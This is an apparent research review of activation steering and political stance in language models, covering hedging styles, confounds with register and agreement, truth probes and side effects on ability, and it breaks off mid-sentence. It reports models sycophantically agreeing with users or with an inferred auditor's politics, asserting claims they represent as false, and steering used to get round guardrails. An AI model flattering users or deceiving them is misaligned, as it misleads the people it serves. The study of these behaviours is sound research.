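The Instruct model writes its balanced answers in a recognisable style, calling the subject complex and then listing perspectives under headings. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) defines hedging as avoiding a plain yes or no by bringing in an opposing view, and distinguishes this from expressing uncertainty. A model can hedge about a $15 minimum wage even if it would reliably support one when forced to choose.

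Alignment training seems to teach much of this style through the first few words. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that alignment gives answers a numbered, step-by-step structure and has most of its effect near the beginning. In one example, opening the answer to a factual question with "To find" changed the style of the whole answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) argues that a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", are enough to make a base model's continuations about as predictable as an aligned model's. Similarly, an answer that begins by calling abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" is unlikely to go on to argue for one side.

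An answer can look balanced because it says very little. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two ways this happens. "Encyclopedia prose" is writing too short and general to reveal a lean, and "verdict avoidance" means listing facts about both sides at length without ever assessing them. The researchers therefore score helpfulness as well as neutrality. Readers may also notice a slant in answers that Tam calls neutral. In the human evaluation in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal.

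Hedging can also enter a steering vector, depending on what the researcher subtracts. Let the first coordinate be position and the second be how firmly the text commits to a side. Suppose left-wing editorials average (−1, 1), right-wing editorials (1, 1) and balanced summaries (0, 0). Then

right − left = (2, 0)

right − balanced = (1, 1)

Adding the second vector makes the model more opinionated as well as more right-wing. Subtracting it pushes the model left but also makes it hedge more, so the left-wing essays may turn into bland summaries. This is a disadvantage of building the vector by subtracting a neutral prompt, a method that worked well for Ye and colleagues on non-political targets. Researchers can detect the problem by rating position and commitment separately for both positive and negative α.

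### Does alignment training cut the link between politics and text?

Tam claims that alignment training leaves the partisan directions in the Instruct model but stops them from affecting the text. This is a stronger claim than that the model has learned to hedge. As evidence, Tam reports that five policy features were inactive on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model, and that steering with policy features changed the base model's text but left the Instruct model's text balanced.

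The inactive features are weak evidence. This kind of sparse autoencoder keeps the 64 most active features and sets the rest to zero, so a zero means only that a feature missed the top 64. The policy features were mostly inactive in the base model too. The anti-Biden feature responded to the Heritage Foundation prompt, and a feature labelled social-justice advocacy responded to six prompts, including ones about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

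Tam also points out that steering changed the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this to show that the Instruct model's representations still respond. But the equality follows from arithmetic:

(h + αd) · ω − h · ω = α(d · ω)

The activation h cancels out, so the change in score would be the same in any model, no matter how it then used the added vector. A more informative test would measure the score several layers later, after the model has processed the added vector.

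Steering with the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", though without steering it called them a good idea. The Instruct model described the programmes neutrally either way. This is a real difference between the models, but it is the only clear reversal among the printed examples. In the other two political examples, steering pushed the base model towards progressive views on subjects where its unsteered text was already progressive. Steering didn't change either model's advice about steak, so that prompt is no evidence that the Instruct model is harder to steer.

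Steering can still change the Instruct model's positions, because it reversed the same model's positions on Medicare for All and the minimum wage in Tam's earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam accepts this and describes steering along the full direction as a way around the model's guardrails. The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict.

| | Earlier paper | Later paper |
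|---|---|---|
| Direction in the printed examples | Full partisan direction | One policy feature |
| Strength | 15 to 30% of the activation's length | 6 units, or very roughly 17% |
| Form of the Instruct model's text | Continues the sentence, often like a news article | Replies like a chatbot |
| Result | Some positions reverse | Answers stay balanced |

The 17 per cent figure is based on the average activation length of about 35 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured at layer 19 of this model. That average covers only prompt tokens. In their Qwen model, answer tokens had much shorter activations, so 6 units could be a larger share. The earlier paper also gives a second description of its steering strength, as proportional to the activation's existing position along ω, which would make the push much smaller. If the percentages are right, though, the later experiment did not simply use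 a weaker push.

The choice of direction is a better explanation. At the same strength, a policy feature moves the partisan score only about an eighth as far as ω does. Single features also often make poor steering vectors. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished features that detect something in the input from features that promote particular words in the output. In two Gemma models, few features did both, and middle-layer features tended to do neither strongly. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Tam selected features from layer 18 of 32 by the tweets that activated them, so weak effects would not be surprising. But this doesn't explain why the base model responded to the anti-Biden feature.

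The format could explain that. In the earlier paper, the Instruct model continued half-finished sentences much as a base model would. In the later one, it replied as an assistant, and steering had to overcome its tendency to open with a balanced summary. Kim and colleagues may have avoided this tendency in their chat-tuned models by starting each answer with "I believe that".

Alignment training may also make models harder to steer in general. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which concerns honesty, tested OLMo-3-7B at several stages of training. In the branch trained for chat and safety, a score for steering success fell from 1.8 after the first stage to 0.3 at the end. In a branch trained on reasoning, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4, so the effect depends on the type of training.

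Other evidence counts against a general cut. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a truthfulness direction from the Llama 3.1 8B base model steered the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base-model confidence directions could change tuned models' stated confidence in three model families. In the Llama comparison from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, training even strengthened the components that carry a stated opinion.

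The safest reading is that the Instruct model resists steering with these features when it is replying as an assistant. To find out why, a researcher could steer both models with ω and with single features, scaling each vector to the same fraction of the activation's norm, and run the Instruct model with and without the chat template. If the Instruct model's stance reversed only without the template, the format would explain the conflict. If it reversed with ω but not with single features, with or without the template, the choice of direction would explain it.

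### Subtracting a style direction

Balancing the styles of the training texts is one way to keep register out of a vector. If it's too late for that, a researcher can find a style direction s of length 1 and remove it from the vector, much as Tam removed the partisan direction from activations:

v′ = v − (v · s)s

The style direction should come from pairs of texts that take the same position in different registers, such as a memo and an angry post that both support a higher minimum wage, and a similar pair that opposes it. Models seem to have usable directions for register. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports that features for informal language changed the formality of text in nine languages, although about 10 per cent of the outputs switched language, mostly to English.

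Suppose the stance direction is (1, 0) and the style direction is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. If the contrast captures two units of stance and one of style, the vector is

v = 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Its component along the style direction is 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, so the subtraction gives

v′ = (2.6, 0.8) − 2.2(0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96)

The new vector is at right angles to the style direction, but it has only 1.28 of the two units of stance the researcher wanted, a loss of 36 per cent. The share lost is the square of the cosine between the stance and style directions, here 0.6². It would be 9 per cent for a cosine of 0.3 and 81 per cent for a cosine of 0.9.

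Multiplying v′ by about 1.56 brings the stance component back to 2, but it also makes the second coordinate −1.5. This is almost twice the size of the original 0.8 and has the opposite sign, so the correction may introduce a new side effect.

Another option is to subtract only part of the style component. *RASteer* (2026) similarly removes a smaller fraction of a concept from image generators when it overlaps more with another, because full removal would weaken the intended effect. In the example, subtracting half the style component gives (1.94, −0.08). This keeps nearly all the intended stance, but also half the movement along the style direction.

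A position and a way of writing may overlap partly because some wording is part of the argument. Calling employers "job creators", for example, implies an argument against burdening them with a higher minimum wage. Removing every partisan phrase could therefore remove part of the case against the increase.

### When the style comes back

A model may have several directions for the same style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared two kinds of vector for imitating an author. The two were nearly at right angles but imitated the style about equally well, so subtracting one could leave the other untouched. Subtracting one direction after another until a classifier can no longer detect a concept may badly damage other concepts, according to *SwordBench* (2026), which studies image representations.

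Style can also return after the subtraction because the model has learned to associate it with the position. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3.5-9B, trained on documents about invented characters who each had two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a cheerful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers built a vector for the first trait and checked whether steering with it also produced the second. They then subtracted the second trait's direction, using the formula above, and repeated the test.

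| Trait steered towards | Second trait | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The subtraction made almost no difference. Each figure is the highest rate across all the layers and strengths tested, with ten questions per setting, so one answer changes a rate by 10 percentage points. The second trait never appeared when Hahm and colleagues steered a model that had not been trained on the documents, so the link came from that training.

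A language model's training data also contains many texts in which a political position and a register occur together. A stance vector with no style component at layer 18 could still make the model write memos if later layers link the position to a memo style. Researchers therefore have to check the generated text for length, lists, hedges and cited sources at each steering strength. They can also fix the format, for example by asking for two sentences on the minimum wage with no sources. If steering with the style direction alone changes whether those answers support raising the minimum wage, the style direction probably carries some of the position too.

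## Is the vector separate from agreement and honesty?

A vector that carries no style can still work by making the model more likely to agree with the statements it is given. Many political tests ask whether the model agrees with a statement, so a more agreeable model can appear to have changed its politics. Steering can also make the model's factual claims less accurate, and a test of stance alone won't show this.

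### Reversing half the statements

Suppose a model has no economic views and agrees with 4 of any 10 statements. A researcher tests it on ten statements for which agreeing is the left-wing answer, such as "Congress should raise the minimum wage". A vector that only makes the model more likely to agree could raise its left-wing answers from 4 to 8 without giving it any economic views.

The researcher then reverses five of the statements, so that "raise the minimum wage" becomes "cut the minimum wage". The table compares the agreement vector with one that really shifts the model's political stance to the left.

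| | Unsteered | Agreement vector | Stance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the five left-wing statements | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agrees with the five right-wing statements | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Left-wing answers out of ten | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The last row adds agreement with left-wing statements to disagreement with right-wing ones. In this total, the agreement vector's apparent shift of 40 points disappears, while the stance vector still produces four more left-wing answers.

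Opposite proposals aren't exact reversals, because a model can consistently reject both raising and cutting the minimum wage if its stance is to leave it alone. "Congress should not raise the minimum wage" is an exact reversal of "Congress should raise the minimum wage", but a small model may misread the negation. A careful test would include both opposite proposals and negated ones.

Agreement also differs from general approval, since agreeing that a wage cut is wrong means condemning something. Four statements are enough to separate agreement, approval and stance:

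| Statement | Model becomes more agreeable | Model becomes more approving | Model moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the minimum wage is right | Agrees more | Agrees more | Agrees more |
| Raising the minimum wage is wrong | Agrees more | Agrees less | Agrees less |
| Cutting the minimum wage is right | Agrees more | Agrees more | Agrees less |
| Cutting the minimum wage is wrong | Agrees more | Agrees less | Agrees more |

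Survey researchers reverse the wording of items because people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun (2025), who is not the Braun of the steering studies, tested five models for the same tendency. He rephrased two-answer questions about legal texts as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concluded that, in English, the models tend to answer "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

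His counts suggest instead that models reject a proposition more often when asked whether they agree or disagree with it. When Llama 3.1 8B chose freely between the two answers, it rejected the first one, such as "valid", on 479 of 3,394 English questions. It said "no" to the "agree" wording 1,115 times, which fits a preference for "no", but it also said "yes" to the "disagree" wording 2,004 times, when its free choices implied only 479. The other four models also shifted towards rejection under both wordings. If models do this with political statements too, a questionnaire made up entirely of left-wing statements would make them look more right-wing than they are. Reversing half the items also corrects for that.

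### A vector against flattery that also reduced agreement with facts

A single vector can reduce agreement with both false and true statements. Buchan (2026) tested for this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* by having a user state each side of a topic to Llama 3 8B Instruct in separate conversations. The 25 topics ranged from tea against coffee to whether the Earth is flat or round. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and answer yes or no before explaining. Buchan repeated each of the 50 statements 20 times, with some randomness in how the model chose its words.

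Testing whether a model agrees with users on both sides of a question helps distinguish flattery from a preference. The model agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than movies but usually disagreed when the user preferred movies, which suggests a preference for books. On seven topics, including cats against dogs, it agreed with each side more than 60 per cent of the time, and its agreement averaged 93 per cent.

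Buchan then built a vector at layer 8 by taking the average activation before the model disagreed and subtracting the average before it agreed. At a strength of 2, this vector reduced agreement by 89 per cent on the seven flattering topics. It reduced agreement by 14 per cent on true statements that had started at a similar level of agreement, and by 20 per cent across all the true statements about settled science, such as the Earth being round and vaccines not causing autism. A test using only false claims would have missed the reduction on true statements, because the model almost never agreed that the Earth was flat even before steering.

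So the vector reduced agreement in general, but some answers were much easier to change than others. The lower of the model's two agreement rates on a topic predicted how far steering would move it (r = 0.88, and 0.84 on 12 new topics). If a model readily agrees with both a wage increase and a wage cut, its answers may be easy to steer because it has no firm position on the issue. A large shift on that question would be little evidence of how the vector would affect a firmer position.

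Buchan also asked whether the model represents flattering and factual agreement differently. The main directions of variation in its activations overlapped much less between the two kinds of agreement (0.15 on a scale where 1 is identical) than between random halves of the same data (0.32). The steering vector nevertheless lay almost equally along both sets of directions. Buchan concludes that researchers may not be able to use a distinction they can detect in a model to change it. However, the flattering examples covered topics like tea and cats, while the factual ones covered topics like vaccines and the moon landing. The lower overlap could therefore come from the difference in topics, since each random half contained a mixture of both.

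The results depended on the prompt's wording. Replacing the casual friend with a neutral prompt cut agreement on the flattering topics from 93 to 5 per cent before any steering. Steering at a strength of 1 then reduced agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 per cent, whereas the drop under the casual prompt was only 3 per cent. This is a case study of one small model. The same method barely reduced flattery on Mistral 7B, so that test couldn't show whether the side effect carries over.

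### Several kinds of agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) obtained a more selective vector from a different contrast. The paper used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, and built separate vectors for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the vector for agreeing with false claims changed that behaviour by an average of 17 percentage points across the layers. The larger of its effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1 point.

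This result also counts against a simpler explanation, that the vector just makes the model give wrong answers. If it did, the model would have agreed less often with users whose claims were true.

The two agreement directions were almost identical in Qwen's early layers (cosine 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). Layer 8, which Buchan used, may therefore have been too early to separate them. But Buchan's vector was also unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24. Part of the explanation is probably that Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled true and false claims separately.

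Flattery about facts may also differ from flattery about opinions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied conversations in which the model first corrected a false claim or declined to endorse an opinion. The user then objected, and the model either gave in or held firm. A probe trained on factual cases in Gemma 3 12B had an AUC of 0.98 on other factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUCs were 0.91 and 0.61. The steering vectors for factual and opinion flattery had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

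A researcher who checked that a stance vector didn't make a model accept false sums could still miss an increased tendency to endorse the user's politics. On Llama 3.1 8B, which many of the political studies use, Baez and colleagues reduced opinion flattery to 7 per cent with separate vectors, compared with 14 per cent with a combined one. The two kinds of conversation also differed in other ways, so some of the separation may come from the data.

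Explicit words of agreement also seem to strengthen a vector. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three vectors for giving in on multiple-choice questions. The most effective one came from replies that included, for example, an apology for the mistake or a statement of disagreement. If the left-wing examples for a stance vector begin with "I agree" more often than the right-wing ones, that wording could account for much of the vector's effect.

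Steering can reduce flattery without making a model deny facts. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models of 27 and 32 billion parameters with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. On philosophical questions, these vectors reduced the two models' preference for the user's answer by 68 and 98 per cent as much as a vector built for that purpose. On 16 factual claims, half of them true, the larger model gave the correct fact every time, whether it was unsteered, steered towards Skeptic or Judge, or steered with the purpose-built vector.

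An earlier keyword count had suggested that the purpose-built vector did worse, but the count had missed correct answers, and the difference disappeared after regrading. A single AI reviewer, not blinded to which vector had produced each answer, did the regrading and gave credit whenever the correct fact appeared. An answer to a user who was right could therefore pass even if it included "I must respectfully disagree", as long as it also stated the correct fact. Buchan would have counted that answer as disagreement, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

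The role vectors had cosines between −0.17 and 0.17 with the purpose-built vector. As with style, subtracting one agreement direction from a political vector may therefore leave another in place, so a researcher still has to test the remaining vector with reversed items.

### Facts and values in the same question

Some political questions have no factual answer. If steering only changes how much weight a model gives to higher pay and to lost jobs, its recommendation can change without the model saying anything false.

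The question "Would a $15 minimum wage be good for low-paid workers?" mixes a judgement about what is good for workers with predictions about pay and jobs. Steering can change either part, and in Tam's experiments it also produced quotations with no traceable source. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) argues that tests of a model's political positions don't show whether ideology distorts its checkable claims. The distinction between judgement and prediction matters because a user may read a prediction about jobs as a summary of the evidence.

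A model that makes a false claim may be dishonest, representing the claim as false but outputting it anyway, or it may have the fact wrong. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to measure both the model's output and what the model represents as true.

### Crossing truth with political side

The design that separates stance from factual accuracy uses four kinds of statement. The prompt might summarise a study in which a higher minimum wage increased pay by 8 per cent and reduced employment by 2 per cent, and the model then labels each statement true or false.

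| | Supports a raise | Opposes a raise |
|---|---|---|
| True | The study found that pay rose | The study found that employment fell |
| False | The study found that employment rose | The study found that pay fell |

To test knowledge instead of reading, the researcher would use established facts that the unsteered model gets right. Each cell needs many statements of similar length and familiarity. Otherwise the true left-wing claims might be better known than the true right-wing ones.

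Each possible effect of leftward steering has its own pattern:

| Effect of the vector | True-left | False-left | True-right | False-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in factual claims | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| More agreement | Accepts more | Accepts more | Accepts more | Accepts more |
| Less accuracy | Accepts less | Accepts more | Accepts less | Accepts more |
| Partisan bias about facts | Accepts more | Accepts more | Accepts less | Accepts less |

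The first row, together with a changed answer to the value question, is what a vector specific to stance should produce. Real results may combine the patterns. Let TL, FL, TR and FR be the changes in the acceptance rates, in the order of the columns. Then

agreement = (TL + FL + TR + FR) / 4

accuracy = (TL − FL + TR − FR) / 4

partisan bias = (TL + FL − TR − FR) / 4

An accuracy score alone can hide a strong bias. Suppose that before steering, a model accepts 90 per cent of true statements and 10 per cent of false ones. A leftward vector then triples the odds that it accepts a left-wing statement and divides the odds for a right-wing one by three. The model now accepts 96 per cent of true left-wing statements and 25 per cent of false ones, compared with 75 per cent of true right-wing statements and 4 per cent of false ones. Overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 86 per cent, but seven in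 every eight errors now favour the left.

The researcher can add a truth probe to test honesty. *Social Priors* (2026) fits one to Qwen3-32B using a method that treats affirmed and negated statements separately, so that the word "not" isn't taken as a sign of falsehood. In 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, the probe ranked true statements above false ones 94 to 100 per cent of the time. If a steered model accepts "employment rose" while such a probe still marks the statement as false, the model is asserting something it doesn't represent as true.

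If the probe's score also changes, the cause is less clear. Overlap between the stance vector and the truth direction can shift the score even if the model's knowledge of the fact is unaffected. The researcher should first measure that overlap, then check whether the probe still separates true statements from false ones on each political side.

### Does training for truth move a model left?

Truth and stance might be hard to separate if learning one also changes the other. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They studied reward models, which developers use to score text when training other models. They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing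 and right-wing statements, matched by topic.

The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually bigger for larger models. A simple model that used only short runs of words reproduced the left-wing lean on one dataset but not on the other three, so superficial wording doesn't seem to explain most of the lean.

The size and direction of the lean depended on the topic. Adding the study's general and topic coefficients gives a difference of 0.232 in favour of the left on labour unions, 0.014 in favour of the left on the minimum wage, and 0.031 in favour of the right on taxation. A general link between truth and the left would not produce that reversal. Left-wing statements on some topics may contain more true factual claims, or the models may have learned in earlier training that certain political phrases appear alongside scientific ones.

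The crossed design could distinguish these explanations. A reward model that tracks truth should score a true right-wing statement above a false left-wing one, while one that has learned political associations may do the reverse. Fulay and colleagues used opinions for their political test, so most of their pairs have no correct answer.

Training data is another possible source of the left-wing lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in every training dataset it examined. A model could therefore lean left without any training for truth. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the much stronger claim, in its title, that the lean is inevitable, and treats the number of studies that find it as convincing evidence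 that it exists. But many of those studies use similar questionnaires, so they may share the same errors. Even if the lean is real, it could come from the data and needn't be inevitable.

A more direct experiment for steering would add a truthfulness vector, such as the one Li and colleagues built, and measure the model's stance on value questions with reversed wording. A shift in stance would be evidence that the truth direction also encodes political stance.

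### Can a probe reveal a model's real opinion?

Because a model's answers can be polite, cautious or flattering, it is tempting to treat a political probe as a way of reading what the model really thinks. That conclusion needs at least four premises:

1. The model has a political position that stays the same whoever is asking.
2. The probe measures that position, and not the politics of the text or person the model is reading about.
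3. The model uses what the probe measures when it answers.
4. When the probe and the answer conflict, the probe is the better guide.

Substantial evidence suggests that models do not hold a fixed political position, at least in answers to questionnaires. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only how the person asking described themselves. With no description, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of 500 partisan survey questions. This fell to 14 to 43 per cent when the person described themselves as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93 per cent for a progressive Democrat.

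The default prompt may not be neutral either. When prompted to guess who was asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time. In a smaller test, they answered in 75 per cent of cases that the default user wanted the answer Democrats prefer, close to the 87 per cent for a declared progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits measure an interaction between the model and the person it infers. They note that the models' descriptions of their own expectations may not reflect the computation behind their answers.

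They also point out that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative (r = 0.80), and take this as a sign of accommodation. With six models, that correlation falls just short of significance. It could also arise because models that start further left have further to go to reach a similar endpoint. The large shifts are stronger evidence of accommodation. They show that a researcher can't find a model's stable position by choosing a single prompt and calling it neutral. But they don't prove that the models have no stable position, since people who have opinions also adjust what they say to their company.

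There is little evidence that the probe measures the model's own position. Tam, and Kim and colleagues, trained their probes on politicians' party labels and voting scores, so the probes detect other people's politics. Being able to tell a Republican's tweet from a Democrat's doesn't reveal how a person votes, so we shouldn't infer a model's position from the same ability.

Steering better supports the premise that the model uses the information, because adding these directions changed essays. But a probe reading alone doesn't show which way the information pushes an answer. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) demonstrated this with OLMo-2 32B, which judged social media claims true or false after seeing the poster's job. At every stage of training, probes identified almost perfectly whether the model was reading about a lower-status or higher-status worker. Adding the lower-status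 direction moved the base model's verdicts towards "true", but after fine-tuning on example conversations, it moved them towards "false". The effects were under one percentage point, though the reversal held on 400 new claims with predictions fixed in advance.

To trust the probe over the model's answer, a researcher also needs a standard for deciding which is right. For trivia, the researcher can check what the model says before the user objects. Even there, Aamir and Bin Adil found that an apparent direction for giving in to the user nearly vanished on new questions. Political opinions have no answer key, and the default prompt already suggests a particular kind of user.

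A researcher could test the argument by reading a political probe while repeating Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment on an open-weight model. If the probe's score changed with the answers from one user to the next, the probe would probably be measuring the answer the model was about to give. A score that stayed the same while the answers changed would be better evidence of a stable position. The researcher would still need to check that the probe wasn't responding only to the topic, for example by asking about both a wage increase and a wage cut. They would also need to show that changing the activation along the probe's direction shifted the answers for every kind of user.

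## Does reasoning survive a change of stance?

A steered model can get every fact about the minimum wage right and still reason badly from them. Its general ability may fall, making it worse at algebra as well as at political questions. It may keep its ability but stop weighing evidence fairly on the minimum wage. Or it may write a careful argument that has no effect on its answer, because steering fixed the position before the argument began.

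These problems need different tests. Anthropic tested general ability under political steering in 2024, apparently the only such test. No study seems to have steered a model's politics and then measured how it weighs evidence or whether its written reasoning affects its answers. The evidence on those points comes from related experiments.

### Political features and exam scores

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, unlike nearly all the models studied in this field. The researchers took 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology and added each at strengths from −20 to 20. They tested the steered model on MMLU, which covers broad knowledge, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research.

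For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Moving the pro-life feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, and the same change to the left-wing ideologies feature lowered it by 47 points. A model's political answers can therefore change a lot with little loss of the knowledge MMLU tests.

But a broad average can hide damage on one subject. If 2 per cent of the questions were about contested policies and accuracy on those fell by 30 points, the overall score would fall by only 0.6 points. Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which it acknowledges made small effects hard to detect.

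The political change also spread to other issues. The pro-life feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, compared with 3.9 for a feature about immigration itself. So a steady exam score doesn't show that a vector has changed only the intended opinion.

### Fluent text can hide a loss of ability

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty and compassion, and found that the loss in performance depended on the steering method. The table gives MMLU accuracy at the steering strengths the researchers judged best.

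| Method | Honesty vector | Compassion vector |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Add the same vector to every token | about 69 | about 75 |
| Move only tokens below a threshold, to a fixed target | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Move only tokens below a threshold, by mirroring them | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The researchers chose steering strengths that kept the text at least 90 per cent as coherent as normal. With the standard method and the honesty vector, coherence was 89 out of 100, compared with 95 for the unsteered model under an honest prompt. MMLU accuracy still fell by about 13 points. A researcher who checks only that a steered argument reads well could miss this loss.

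In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering lowered Phi-3 Mini's scores on factual recall and reasoning even though the model never refused a test question, so refusals don't necessarily explain such losses.

The mirroring method does less damage because it changes fewer tokens, and changes many of them only slightly. Let u be the steering direction with length 1, ρ the activation's position along it, and m the threshold between the two sides. Then

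h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u  if ρ < m

and the activation stays as it was otherwise. With α = 1, a token one unit below the threshold moves to one unit above it, and a token just below it hardly moves. The fixed-target method moves both to the same distant point.

This protects ability only if exam questions fall on the side of the threshold that the method leaves alone. In Llama, neutral text fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the fixed-target method also changed activations on ordinary exam questions. A political version could have the same problem, since algebra questions could fall on either side of the midpoint between left-wing and right-wing tweets. Researchers can check for this by measuring where unrelated text falls before they steer.

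Short tests may also understate how much steering damages longer arguments. In ten-turn conversations steered towards compassion by the standard method, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 per cent.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Exam scores don't show whether a model has become less thorough or less willing to admit uncertainty. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such changes across 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They applied each vector at five strengths to prompts ranging from coding problems to angry complaints, and another model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours.

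Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. The median change among these pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so adding an arbitrary vector doesn't explain the side effects.

A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the effects. It ranged from making answers terse to making them more elaborate, with more initiative and deeper explanations. Response length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the coupling.

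A political vector could have the same side effect. If a model steered rightward writes two sentences on the minimum wage instead of ten, it has less room to mention opposing evidence, and a rater may conclude that it reasons less fairly. Researchers can reduce this by asking the model for a fixed number of arguments on each side, then judging how it uses them.

Ong and colleagues also found that cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the coupling, or 23 per cent in the best of several variants. One reason is that cosine is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A low cosine between a stance vector and a vector for careful reasoning would therefore be weak evidence that the stance vector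 won't harm careful reasoning.

They got better forecasts by estimating how later layers change the added vector. From ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W that predicts a later activation from an earlier one, and a probe r for each behaviour. The forecast is

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Suppose v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). If the layers in between turn v into (0.8, 0.5), the forecast is 0.5, even though v · r is zero. For the largest predicted side effects, this method got the direction of change right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of the change. A researcher could use it to choose which side effects of a political vector to test, but would still have to test them.

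### Steering as a prior, context as evidence

An able model can still become biased on one issue. To detect that, a researcher has to separate where the model starts from how far evidence moves it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to do so, based on log-odds. If the model gives a position probability p, the log-odds are

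L = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50 per cent gives L = 0, and about 73 per cent gives L = 1. Log-odds are convenient because Bayes' rule becomes addition: the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before, called the prior, plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering shifts the prior, while material in the prompt adds evidence:

L = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the model's starting lean, a is the effect of one unit of steering strength α, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants γ and k describe how the effects of the examples add up. If k is below 1, each added example has less effect than the one before.

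The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the model computes its log-odds for a concept as a weighted sum of the activation's components, steering shifts those log-odds by the same amount before and after the model reads the evidence. Steering likewise shifted Tam's partisan score by the same amount in both models.

They tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas, including psychopathic and nihilistic ones. After reading up to 128 example answers consistent with a persona, the model said whether it would make a given statement. The formula has no term for steering changing the effect of the examples, yet its predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one. So steering seems to have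 changed the model's starting point much more than its response to each example.

This might not apply to political arguments, because an example answer shows the model which role to play, whereas a study of the minimum wage provides information about the world. The formula also failed at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

### Intercept and slope in a minimum wage debate

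Suppose an unsteered model is undecided about a $15 minimum wage. Each study that favours the raise adds 0.5 to its log-odds of supporting it, and each study against subtracts 0.5. The fixed value of 0.5 is a simplification, since the formula above allows later items to add less. If n is the number of studies in favour minus the number against,

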